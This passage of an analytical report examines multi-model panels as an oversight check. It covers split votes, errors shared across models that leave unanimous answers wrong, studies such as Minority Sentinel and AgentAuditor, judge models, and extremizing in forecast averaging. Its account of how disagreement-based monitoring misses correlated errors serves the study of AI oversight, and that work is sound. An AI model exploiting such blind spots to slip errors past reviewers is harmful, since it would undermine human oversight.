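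Many systems get their "panel" by sampling several answers from one model. In *NoisyCoconut*, Jerge and Evans (2026) made each of five small open-weight models follow five different reasoning paths on each question by adding random noise to its internal activity at the start. They report error rates of 40% to 70% when few of the five paths agreed, and generally below 15% when all five did. The table pools their counts for school maths problems and for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and shows OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B separately on MMLU.

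| Paths that agreed | Wrong, school maths, five models | Wrong, MMLU, four models | Wrong, MMLU, gpt-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 6% | 16% | 61% |
| 4 of 5 | 19% | 36% | 63% |
| 3 of 5 | 32% | 54% | 64% |
| 2 of 5 | 62% | 64% | 67% |

For most of the models, agreement between paths was a good guide to the chance of error. It was almost useless for gpt-oss-20B on MMLU, where 262 of the model's 430 unanimous answers were wrong. This may reflect the method more than the model, because Jerge and Evans had to inject the noise differently to stop gpt-oss-20B producing garbled output, and its baseline score of 37% was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Still, the result shows that a model's paths can agree on wrong answers, and the agreement rate alone would not have revealed that these answers were wrong.

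In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found a less extreme version of this in models working normally. Students on a graduate course had drawn 50 answers per question from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which are now old. The questions came from GPQA, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, and from AIME, a mathematics competition. Ding compared how often a model repeated its most common answer with whether that answer was right. The rank correlation was between 0.20 and 0.59, where 1 would mean that more agreement always went with more correct answers and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

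The largest model agreed with itself most often, but its agreement was the weakest sign of a correct answer. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 77% of the entries. Of those answers, 48% were wrong, compared with 52% overall, so an overseer could learn almost nothing from high agreement. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often, but its error rate was 36% when it did, compared with 48% overall. In a smaller check on Claude models, Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate was 20% when agreement was high, compared with 37% overall, while the larger Claude Opus 4.7's was 36%, compared with 42% overall.

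Some of this agreement had nothing to do with the content of the answers. Ding reordered the options on 48 of the GPQA questions and found that the content of GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer stayed the same in every order on only 35% of them, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1. A model that favours one position will keep choosing the same letter and look confident. Shuffling the options between samples should turn at least some of this false agreement into visible disagreement, and it requires no extra samples.

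Sampling from a second company's model doesn't fully solve the problem. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 of the shared GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Given how often each model chose each letter, chance alone would produce about five matches.

Discussion can also remove the warning that a split vote gives. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a panel's majority was wrong on 24 cases before debate, and 16 of those errors came with a split vote. After three rounds of debate, the majority was wrong on 22 cases, and all 22 votes were unanimous. Accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%, but reviewing split votes would have found two-thirds of the errors before the debate and none afterwards. This is another reason to use the votes recorded before discussion.

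### Patterns of disagreement in content moderation

Votes with the same count can reflect different kinds of disagreement. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tested whether the members' reasons add information beyond the vote count. They gave 1,000 online comments to five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano and told each to focus on a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each copy separately decided whether to keep or remove each comment and explained why.

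A program then measured how similar the five explanations were and sorted the comments into four groups. The table shows how much human annotators disagreed about the comments in each group, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Explanations | At least four copies agreed | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Yes | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Yes | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | No | 635 | 0.73 |
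| Similar | No | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most about the comments on which the copies gave similar reasons but reached different decisions. In one such comment, the writer complained that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying everything. The copies noticed the same things, including its degrading language and political context. The copies concerned with harm and community norms wanted to remove it, while those concerned with free expression and the law wanted to keep it.

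Wawer and Chudziak then tried to identify the quarter of comments that had divided the annotators most. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random comment from that quarter above a random comment from the rest. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The four-group pattern scored 0.72, compared with 0.66 for how evenly the votes were divided and 0.68 for how different the explanations were. The gain is modest, and a related measure showed no gain when all five copies had the same prompt. But the vote count alone separates these comments poorly, since fewer than four copies agreed on 762 of the 1,000.

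The target in this experiment was human disagreement, which is not the same as error. Annotators may disagree about a comment that the platform's rules clearly forbid, or agree on a label that is wrong. For some comments there may be no correct decision, only a choice between protecting people from abuse and protecting speech. The result supports sending such cases to a human, because someone has to make that choice. It doesn't show that the same pattern would find factual mistakes. Showing that would require a test on questions with known answers.

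### Errors that no split reveals

A small change to the earlier example of three models and 1,000 questions shows how shared errors defeat a check based on splits. Suppose 50 of the questions are traps, like the one about the capital of Pennsylvania, and all three models get them wrong in the same way. On the other 950, each model is right 90% of the time and errs independently. The expected results, rounded, are these:

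| Votes | Ordinary questions | Trap questions | Group's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | 693 | 0 | right |
| Two right, one wrong | 231 | 0 | right |
| One right, two wrong | 26 | 0 | wrong |
| All three wrong | 1 | 50 | wrong |

The group splits on 257 questions and is wrong on 77. An overseer who reviews every split finds 26 of the 77 errors, and the group is unanimous on the other 51. Reviewing 257 questions chosen at random would find about 20 errors, so reviewing the splits is only slightly better than chance. Without the traps, reviewing every split would find 27 of 28 errors.

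A split vote is still wrong 10% of the time, while a unanimous vote is now wrong 6.9% of the time instead of 0.14%. Yet the correlation between two models' errors across all 1,000 questions is only 0.31, lower than Kohli measured on either of the tests described above. The average correlation can be moderate even when most of a group's errors come from a few questions that every model gets wrong.

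More models of the same kind would make the check worse. Nine models would split on about 582 of the ordinary questions, so the overseer would do more than twice as much reviewing but find only one wrong majority answer instead of 26. All 50 trap answers would still be unanimous.

The traps in this example are an extreme case, because every model gets them wrong. In Kohli's panel only 29 of 280 errors were unanimous, and in the Colombian law panel at most five of 48. With nine or 15 models of varying ability, there is a good chance that at least one will object to an error. The drawback is that both panels disagreed on about two-thirds of the questions. Small panels can miss many more errors. Gorbett and colleagues found that disagreement between two models exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes.

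A split vote is a good reason to check an answer if the models' errors are at least partly independent and splits are not too common. A unanimous vote shows only that the models agree. Estimating how often unanimous answers are wrong requires checking such answers on questions of similar difficulty.

Some errors in unanimous answers can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 2% to 11% were. It can't detect an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

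*Unanimously Wrong* describes another method, which is to challenge a unanimous answer by asking the question again with retrieved evidence against that answer. Across three medical tests, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. Suppose that 13% of unanimous answers are wrong, and that the challenge changes 20% of the wrong ones and 4% of the correct ones. Then about 43% of the changed answers were originally wrong, so they are well worth reviewing, but four-fifths of all the wrong answers would not change.

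A stronger checker may help more. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on data like its training data, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on unfamiliar datasets. Probes trained only to tell true claims from false ones reached 0.90 on familiar data, so the agreement between the two models provided no special signal of their shared errors.

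Sasahara and colleagues note that a panel's members probably share errors if they split less often than independent voters would, after allowing for question difficulty and differences in the members' accuracy. Zhang's stock-picking models are a clear example. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, and three independent voters with about that accuracy would split on roughly 72% of calls. In calm markets, the three models all said "buy" on 97% of the calls they had in common, so they split on at most 3%, and a user who checked only when they disagreed would hardly ever have checked.

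An overseer who reviews only split votes never learns how often unanimous answers are wrong. The simplest way to find out is to check a random sample of them. In the trap example, a random sample of 100 unanimous answers would contain about seven errors, whereas the overseer would expect none if the models were independent.

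## Deciding from the debate record when the minority is right

Reviewing split votes and sampling unanimous ones both require someone who can tell whether an answer is right. A system that has to answer immediately usually has only the record of its own debate, which shows which models changed sides, which offered new arguments and which only agreed. If that record also indicated which lone dissenters were right, a program could correct some of the majority's errors without a reviewer.

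Minority Sentinel, built by He and colleagues, tries to tell from the record of a split debate whether the minority is right. It then keeps the majority's answer or replaces it with the minority's, without answering the question itself.

### How Minority Sentinel works

Each of the panel's three models had a role. GPT-4o-mini was the "Rigorous Auditor", told to distrust groupthink and keep its answer unless it found a genuine error in its own reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the "Balanced Analyst", open to stronger arguments. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the "Intuitive Challenger", encouraged toward unconventional solutions but also told that confident-sounding arguments could sway it. The roles never rotated, so the results can't separate the effect of a model from the effect of its role.

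The models first answered alone. In each of the two debate rounds that followed, they had to state whether they had changed their answer and why. Their instructions were not to change an answer just because others disagreed. The 1,754 questions came from six benchmarks covering science, school maths, everyday reasoning, common misconceptions and ambiguous pronouns.

For each of the 686 debates that ended 2:1, He and colleagues computed 22 features. Ten describe how the models behaved, including how often they changed position, whether the minority held its position throughout, how often each side introduced new arguments, and how often other models endorsed each side's reasoning. Four describe the votes. Two of those, the margin and the number of different final answers, are the same in every 2:1 vote, so they can't help distinguish these debates from one another.

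The other eight features come from GPT-4o, which reads both sides' reasoning without access to the correct answer. It records whether the minority found an error or brought new evidence, and whether the majority's argument had a logical gap or was merely repeated. It also scores each side's reasoning from 1 to 5 and counts the models that switched without giving a substantive reason.

A standard machine-learning program called LightGBM turns these features into a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the minority is right. It builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. He and colleagues trained it on four-fifths of the split debates and scored the remaining fifth, then repeated this with a different fifth each time, so that every debate was scored by a version that was not trained on it.

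The system overturns the majority when the score exceeds a threshold. He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark, trying every value from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01. They kept the one with the highest net gain, provided that at least 95% of the correct majority answers survived. They define their two main measures as follows:

net gain = (right flips − wrong flips) / all questions

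flip precision = right flips / all flips

A right flip replaces a wrong answer with the correct one. If every wrong flip changes a correct answer to a wrong one, net gain equals the change in the system's accuracy.

### What it corrected

| Benchmark | Questions | 2:1 votes | Minority right | Right flips | Wrong flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 332 | 150 | 14.0% | 1 | 0 |
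| MMLU-STEM (science and maths) | 726 | 236 | 20.8% | 16 | 7 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 137 | 76 | 21.1% | 11 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 210 | 76 | 27.6% | 3 | 0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 96 | 33 | 42.4% | 5 | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 253 | 115 | 47.0% | 3 | 2 |
| All | 1,754 | 686 | 25.5% | 39 | 9 |

Minority Sentinel overturned 48 majorities, and 39 of those reversals were correct, a flip precision of 81%. This raised accuracy by 1.71 percentage points, from 74.3% to 76.0%. A perfect system would have identified all 175 correct minorities and gained 10.0 points. Always trusting the minority lowered accuracy by 19.16 points, and the GPT-4o judge lowered it by 1.37.

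The two negative figures probably overstate the damage. He et al. count a flip as wrong whenever the minority's answer is wrong, but on a question with more than two options the majority may be wrong too. Such a flip replaces one wrong answer with another and leaves accuracy unchanged. Always trusting the minority could therefore have lowered accuracy by at most 19 points.

The behavioural features contributed the most. Used alone, they produced 31 right flips and nine wrong ones. Without them, the system made 35 right flips and 15 wrong ones. The decision trees relied most often on how much endorsement each side's reasoning had received. Leaving out GPT-4o's assessments had less effect, with 32 right flips and seven wrong, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on a second model reading the arguments. Removing the four voting features slightly improved the result, which is unsurprising because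 two of them never vary.

He and colleagues read the nine wrong flips. In three, the question was ambiguous and the answer key had adopted the majority's interpretation. In the other six, the majority was right, but the minority behaved as correct minorities often do, holding its position and offering what looked like independent arguments. GPT-4o-mini was the lone objector in six of the nine. It had been prompted to resist changing its answer, so its persistence may have come more from its instructions than from the strength of its case. Seven of the nine came from MMLU-STEM, where a wrong argument can sound expert.

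### How far to trust the gain

He and colleagues fitted the thresholds to the same debate scores on which they reported the results, although the classifier itself had not trained on those debates. This makes the gain look larger than it would be on new questions. It also weakens the finding that all six benchmarks improved. A very high threshold flips almost nothing, so the best of 91 thresholds was unlikely to show a loss, and the improvement on WinoGrande consists of one flip.

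Repeating the analysis with 20 random seeds gave gains of 1.31 to 2.00 points, so the result doesn't depend on chance variation in training. However, every repeat used the same debates and the same way of choosing thresholds. He et al. acknowledge the risk of overfitting, especially on ARC-Challenge, where only 14 minorities were right.

The best single threshold for all six benchmarks gave a net gain of 1.08 points, or about 19 extra correct answers instead of 30. Even this is a little optimistic, because that threshold was also chosen on the same scores. A fairer test would choose the threshold on one set of debates and apply it to another.

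It is also unclear how well the method would work on other panels. If two of three models agree, the only possible split is 2:1, but five models can split 4:1, 3:2 or among several answers. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared groups of three, five and seven. Discussion turned a wrong initial majority into a correct final answer in 19.5% of cases with three agents and about 22% with five or seven, but larger groups also overrode correct minorities more often. Models newer than Minority Sentinel's three debaters may also make different mistakes and behave differently when they are wrong.

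Above all, Minority Sentinel can act only on debates that remain split, and not all do. *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, which responds directly to He and colleagues, tested a panel of seven models that judged whether computer programs were correct. In the 291 cases that could be followed through every round, the vote was unanimous in 39.5% before discussion, 95.2% after one round and 99.3% after three. The majority was right in both of the remaining split votes, so Minority Sentinel would have had nothing to correct.

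Most of that convergence didn't depend on seeing other judges' answers. When the judges reconsidered alone, unanimity rose about 80% as much as it did in the full debate. The 291 cases were also easier than average, because the study dropped cases in which a judge's response was unreadable, and those tended to be the contested ones. The panel in He and colleagues' study was still split on 39% of questions after two rounds, perhaps because its prompts discouraged giving in. The debate record can only be used this way if the debate leaves some disagreement to examine.

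### A check on WinoGrande

He et al. studied whether the minority was right. They did not study whether a split predicted error, but their WinoGrande figures can be used to check this because each WinoGrande question has only two options.

The majority answered 281 of the 332 questions correctly (84.6%). The lone model was right in 21 of the 150 split votes, so the majority must have been right in the other 129. That leaves 152 correct answers among the 182 unanimous votes. The majority was therefore wrong less often in split votes (14.0%) than in unanimous ones (16.5%).

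A split did not signal a higher risk of error here. The difference between the two rates could easily be chance, and the sample is small enough that split votes might really be about five percentage points more likely to be wrong. Even that would be far smaller than the 73-fold difference in the example of three independent models.

The calculation assumes that every model chose one of the two options, which makes every vote either 2:1 or unanimous. It also assumes that the published accuracy covers all 332 questions and the final round of voting. The subtraction doesn't work on the other benchmarks, because both sides of a split can be wrong and three models can give three different answers.

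On CommonsenseQA, the majority was right on about 139 of 253 questions, and the lone model was right in 54 of the 115 splits. If the majority was right in all 61 other splits, it was right on only 78 of the remaining 138 questions, or 57%. But if both sides were wrong in 60 of those 61 splits, the majority was right on all 138. The published totals fit either case, so they don't show whether a split was a useful sign that the majority was wrong.

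The WinoGrande votes came after two rounds of discussion, which may have removed the more informative disagreements. Before any discussion, the panel in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* was right on 65.3% of 4:3 votes and 85.5% of the rest.

### Auditing the points where reasoning diverges

Minority Sentinel relies mainly on the debaters' behaviour. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the arguments, concentrating on where they diverge. Its system, AgentAuditor, breaks each model's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean much the same. This produces a tree that branches wherever the models take different approaches. At each fork, an auditor model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses the better-supported branch.

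In one example, six friends will each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight, so they need three of each. One model adds the cheese and pepperoni slices together, so it can't correctly convert the total into pizzas. Another counts someone called Kate as a seventh eater. Each mistake is easy to see at the step where it occurs, but much harder to notice in a long solution that otherwise reads well.

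The auditor may still favour the more popular branch, because it can see how many models support each one. Yang and colleagues therefore trained it on pairs of branches from questions with known answers. In each pair, one branch led to the correct answer and the other to a wrong one. They balanced the pairs so that popularity alone would not reveal the better branch.

With small Llama and Qwen models, AgentAuditor beat majority voting on every combination of benchmark and debate method in the main experiments, by an average of about 3.2 percentage points. The advantage shrinks when the vote is already reliable. On GSM8K, panels of Qwen2.5-7B scored 92% to 94% by majority vote, and AgentAuditor added only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

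In a separate comparison on GSM8K, AgentAuditor chose the minority's answer in 65% of the cases where the minority was right, and kept the majority's answer in 97% of the cases where the majority was right. An ordinary judge model did so in 7% and 90% of those cases, respectively. The judge's rates imply a GSM8K score of about 76%, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 83% reported in the main results. The comparison may come from different debates.

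The most informative tests used questions with open-ended answers. On MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several passages, three models disagreed on about 60% of the questions. The trained auditor overturned the majority vote on half of those, and only 25.8% of its changes produced a correct answer. Overall accuracy still rose from 29.8% to 34.2%, even though 25.8% would be a very low flip precision by He and colleagues' measure.

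The percentages show why. They imply about 730 changes, of which about 190 corrected an error. Since the net gain was about 106 correct answers, roughly 80 changes must have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The other 460 or so replaced one wrong answer with another. Flip precision is therefore a poor guide when both sides are often wrong, and results for multiple-choice and open-ended questions can't be compared directly.

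The same data give another estimate of how often an outvoted answer is right. A correct answer lost the vote on about 20% of the disputed MuSiQue questions and 18% of those from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. These rates are somewhat below He and colleagues' 25.5%, though they include three-way disagreements. None of the models was right on 56% of the disputed MuSiQue questions and 38% of those from TriviaQA, so an overseer who assumed that one side of each dispute was right would often be mistaken.

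Yang and colleagues' GSM8K scores also raise a doubt about He and colleagues' sample. On the 137 GSM8K questions in that sample, the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 was right only 70.8% of the time, far below the scores of the small Qwen panels. He and colleagues don't explain how they chose the questions. They may have used unusually hard ones, or their program may have marked some correct answers as wrong. Either would affect the minority-correct rate, and 11 of Minority Sentinel's 39 right flips came from GSM8K.

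### When a model judge helps

He and colleagues argue that GPT-4o judged badly because it shares the debaters' blind spots, and that a classifier that is not a language model avoids the problem. Kohli and others did find that models' errors are correlated. But AgentAuditor's auditor is also a language model, usually from the same family as the debaters, and it beat the vote on both sets of open-ended questions even before its special training. How the judge receives the evidence evidently matters, since an ordinary judge that read the same reasoning in full made no clear difference on MuSiQue and lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 1.3 points.

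The judge's results also depend on how often the minority is right. GPT-4o recovered 40% of the correct minorities and wrongly sided with the minority in 18% of the other splits. If those rates held on every benchmark, the judge would break even when the minority is right in about 32% of splits. It would raise accuracy on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, where the minority is right more often than that, and lower it on the other four benchmarks. He and colleagues also told the judge to go by the quality of the reasoning, not the number of votes. Minority Sentinel, by contrast, used a threshold tuned for caution.

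A much larger experiment supports combining the two kinds of evidence. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, took 81,390 sets of eight answers and had a model rank the reasoning behind them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote and ranked the answers in most of the experiment. Majority voting was right 63.8% of the time, and the judge's first choice 69.0%. Counting every vote but giving more weight to answers the judge ranked highly did best, at about 70.9%.

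The judge was least reliable on questions where correct answers were rarest, ranking a wrong answer above a correct one more than half the time. Following the judge still improved accuracy where a few of the model's answers were correct, because the majority there was almost always wrong. Where more than 62.5% of the model's answers were correct, following the judge's first choice lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. The judge's advantage also shrank as the number of answers grew, from 13.5 points with two answers to nothing measurable with 16.

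These gains may be larger than an ordinary panel would get. Ji and colleagues prompted each run to consider a different option so that the answers would vary more. This probably produced more wrong answers than usual, and so gave the judge more errors to correct. On medical questions without these prompts, five copies of the model answered independently, discussed the question and sent their arguments to a judge. This method was 42.2% accurate, compared with 41.1% for a simple vote. When a correct answer was outnumbered at the start, the final answer was the most popular wrong one 73% of the time.

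*PoTRE* (2026) reports that a model that wrote the final answer after reading four agents' reasoning recovered 22% to 41% of the correct answers that had been outvoted. A recovery rate doesn't count the correct majorities that a method overturns, so this range doesn't establish that the method is better than Minority Sentinel, which recovered 22%. In He and colleagues' debates, GPT-4o recovered 40% of the correct minority answers and still lowered accuracy.

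The panel can also discuss the question again. In one set of runs in *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026), a coordinating program reopened the discussion when it detected signs of trouble, such as a 2:1 vote. This corrected 49 of 172 wrong first majorities but turned 23 correct ones wrong. In one success, the correct answer was C, and another round changed the agents' answers from C, A and A to C, B and C. In one failure, each agent began with a different answer, one of them correct, and the group settled on a wrong one.

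### Reversing the vote or ranking cases

The evidence so far supports using a score like Minority Sentinel's to rank cases for human review, but not yet letting the score reverse votes by itself. A reliable reviewer who checked the 48 cases that Minority Sentinel overturned would have accepted the 39 right flips and rejected the nine wrong ones, raising accuracy by 2.2 percentage points instead of 1.7. Checking 48 split votes at random would have found only about 12 correct minorities. The tuned thresholds favor Minority Sentinel in this comparison, so its real advantage over random checking is probably smaller.

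Ranking cases for review also works with a less accurate score than reversing votes does. A vote should be reversed only if the minority is more likely to be right than the majority. If the score were an accurate probability, reversing every vote that scored above 0.5 would raise accuracy. With one threshold for all benchmarks, He and colleagues saw a gain only at 0.61 or higher, so the scores were too high. A reviewer who starts with the highest-scoring cases needs only the order to be roughly right. The order was useful overall (AUROC 0.74) and excellent on GSM8K (0.96), but only slightly better than chance on WinoGrande (0.58).

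Net gain also gives every error the same weight. If two models classify a scan as normal and the third flags possible cancer, wrongly overturning the majority leads to an unnecessary examination, while wrongly keeping its answer may delay treatment. A reviewer can take this difference into account, which isn't possible with a threshold chosen to maximise accuracy.

A human reviewer, though, needs a score for how likely the group's answer is to be wrong, which is not quite the same as how likely the minority is to be right. In He and colleagues' debates, the majority's answer was wrong on about 451 questions, and on about 276 of those the minority did not have the correct answer either.

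*DiscoUQ* (Jiang, 2026) estimates the probability that the majority is right when models disagree. Five copies of Qwen3.5-27B with different roles answered 2,750 questions without discussion. When they disagreed, the same model rated features such as the strength of the minority's argument, how far both sides used the same evidence, and how early their reasoning diverged. A simple statistical model then turned these ratings into a probability. Its average AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the vote count. Its estimates were also closer to the actual error rates, with an average gap of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the vote count.

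Unlike Minority Sentinel, this score was tested on benchmarks it had not been trained on. When Jiang trained it on three benchmarks and tested it on the fourth, the average AUROC was still 0.80. The practical benefit varied by benchmark. On MMLU, a system that had to get 95% of its answers right could answer 66% of the questions using the score, but only 40% using the vote count. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, neither method could reach 95% accuracy on more than 1% of the questions.

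Jiang's results also give a reason not to rule out model judges. On MMLU, a single model that read all five answers and gave its own was right on at least 90% of all the questions. The majority vote could reach 90% accuracy only by leaving out about a sixth of them. On StrategyQA, however, the same judge could not reach 90% on any useful share of the questions.

The members' stated confidence can sometimes help with unanimous errors, which a score based on disagreement can't. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B to give a probability for every option, and averaged the results. Using questions with known answers, they set a cut-off so that the options above it would include the correct one at least 95% of the time. If only one option passes, the system acts on it. If several pass, a human receives the shortlist, and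 if none passes, the case goes to full review.

In 586 debates, all three models ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. In 82% of these, the system would not have acted alone, because the cut-off left either no option or more than one. Simpler rules, such as escalating whenever the highest average probability is low, caught about as many. The more elaborate method adds the shortlist and the 95% guarantee. That guarantee holds on average across questions like those used to set the cut-off, not for each answer.

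Reversing votes automatically could still make sense where no human can review the cases and the two kinds of error are about equally harmful. The operator would first need to choose the threshold on one set of debates and show a gain on another, with the same models and the same kind of question. School maths is the most promising area, because a wrong step is often easy to recognise once someone points it out, though Minority Sentinel's perfect record there is based on only 11 reversals.

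## Forecast averaging and extremizing: what they do to an outlying view

When panel members give probabilities instead of choosing an answer, a dissenter can influence the average without winning a vote. But averaged forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, so many forecasting systems "extremize" them by moving them closer to 0% or 100%. Extremizing usually makes forecasts more accurate, but it also moves them away from a lone dissenter's forecast.

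### Why averages are too timid

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, trace the problem partly to the fact that the probability scale stops at 0% and 100%. If the evidence justifies a forecast of 90%, a forecaster can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low. If three forecasters then say 55%, 90% and 98.5%, the middle forecast is correct but the mean is only 81%.

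The other reason is that forecasters keep their forecasts moderate because they know they lack information. Someone with one strong clue that an event will happen may say only 60%, since evidence they haven't seen could point the other way. But if ten people each say 60% because of a different clue, the ten clues together justify much more confidence. Suppose the event had even odds beforehand and the clues are independent. The odds then multiply, as they did for votes under the margin rule. Ten forecasts of 60%, or 3 to 2, give combined odds of about 58 to 1, or 98%, while their mean is still 60%.

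Baron and colleagues at first expected only the ends of the scale to matter. If so, the median, or middle forecast, would have needed no correction, because errors are about as likely to fall above the right value as below it. But extremizing improved the median too, which puzzled them, and they proposed the second reason to explain it.

### The extremizing formula

The usual formula replaces a combined probability p with

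pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1−p)ᵃ)

An exponent a above 1 moves the probability away from 50%, and an exponent below 1 moves it closer. To see how, divide the new probability of the event by the new probability that it won't happen. The denominators cancel and leave odds of (p/(1−p))ᵃ. Taking logarithms gives

a × log(p/(1−p))

so the formula multiplies the log odds by a. If forecasters hold back by shrinking their log odds to half of what the full evidence would justify, an exponent of 2 undoes it.

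Baron and colleagues tried the formula on first-year data from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast international events in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. For 80 questions with two possible outcomes, they found the exponents that gave the lowest Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

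| Forecasts combined | Best exponent | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Others, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Others, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The less expert forecasters needed larger exponents, presumably because they knew they were missing more information. The median needed less correction than the mean, as expected from the argument about the ends of the scale.

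These gains are somewhat overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose the exponents on the same questions they scored. They also left out a question they considered misleading, on which the mean forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing makes such a forecast worse, and a dissenter is most valuable on this kind of question. Some of the questions they kept had such surprising outcomes that the best exponent for that question alone would have been negative, which would move the forecast to the other side of 50%.

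### Information overlap

The right exponent depends on how much of their information the forecasters share. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see one flip come up heads. Each should put the probability that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the combined answer is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is 4/5, because two heads in a row are stronger evidence than one. The two forecasts are the same in both cases, but the correct exponent is 1 in the first and 2 in the second.

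They also work out a more general case, in which N well-calibrated forecasters each use the same amount of information and every pair shares a fraction λ of it. If each forecaster knows only a little, the best exponent is roughly

N / (1 + (N−1)λ)

which is the formula for the effective number of votes, with shared information in place of correlated errors. (Their calculation uses a slightly different scale from log odds, so the match is approximate.) For ten forecasters with nothing in common, the exponent is about 10. If they share half their information it falls to 1.8, and if they share 90% it is only 1.1.

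### One dissenter among ten

Suppose nine forecasters say 20% and one says 90%. The mean is 27%, and extremizing it with an exponent of 2.5 gives about 8%, which is lower than any of the ten forecasts. The dissenter still has some effect, because ten forecasts of 20% would have given 3% with the same exponent. An exponent of 1.4 would give about 20%, which is what the mean would have been if the dissenter had agreed with everyone else. Ten forecasters who all said 27% would also get 8% with an exponent of 2.5, because the formula uses only the mean.

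Whether 8% is sensible depends on what the forecasters know. The table shows the best combined probability in four situations, assuming even odds before anyone saw evidence.

| What lies behind the ten forecasts | Best combined probability |
|---|---|
| All ten have independent evidence | 0.003% |
| The nine share the same evidence, and the dissenter made a mistake | 20% |
| The nine share the same evidence, and the dissenter has separate evidence | 69% |
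| The dissenter has the nine's evidence and more | 90% |

If all ten have independent evidence, the dissenter's evidence is real, but the other nine pieces outweigh it. Extremizing is right in that case, and an exponent of 2.5 is far too small. If the nine have all read the same news report, their forecasts count as one. The combined odds are then 1/4 × 9, or 9 to 4 in favour of the event, and extremizing has moved the answer in the wrong direction. The ten numbers are the same in every row, so no formula based only on them can be right in all four situations.

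A program could instead extremize each forecast before averaging. With the same exponent, this gives 13% rather than 8%, because the dissenter's 90% becomes 99.6%. However, Baron and colleagues report that this method did worse than extremizing the average in their unpublished data. They suggest that it also strengthens forecasts on the wrong side of 50%.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar estimate the overlap from the forecasts themselves. Their method treats similar forecasts as a sign of shared information and forecasts far from 50% as a sign of knowledge. The simple formula treats the two groups of ten the same, but this method would extremize only the divided group, because ten identical forecasts of 27% suggest complete overlap. Dissent therefore leads the method to move the answer further from the dissenter. This happens because the method assumes that every pair of forecasters shares the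 same amount of information, which rules out a group where nine people share one source and the tenth has another. Their general model allows unequal overlaps, but estimating them requires forecasts from the same people on many questions.

### Medians and trimmed means

A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging the rest, and a median ignores the size of every forecast except those in the middle. Both give exactly 20% in the example, and would do so even if the dissenter had said 21% or 99%, so they discard the dissent completely. That is a good way to handle a typing error or a misread question, but not a dissenter who has a source the others lack.

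Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues compared these methods on four years of Good Judgment Project data in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*. They used a statistical model to divide each method's effect on the Brier score into three parts: less random error, less systematic bias, and better use of the forecasters' information. For untrained forecasters working alone, averaging forecasts made 30 days before the outcome improved the expected score by about 0.07 by reducing random error. But averaging also pulled forecasts towards 50% and discarded some information, which offset about 0.02 of that gain.

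Enough trimming removed almost all of the added bias, but there is no principled way to decide in advance how much to trim. Averaging on a stretched scale similar to log odds worked about as well and avoided that choice. It also keeps the dissenter's forecast in the average. In the example, averaging the log odds gives 26%, close to the ordinary mean.

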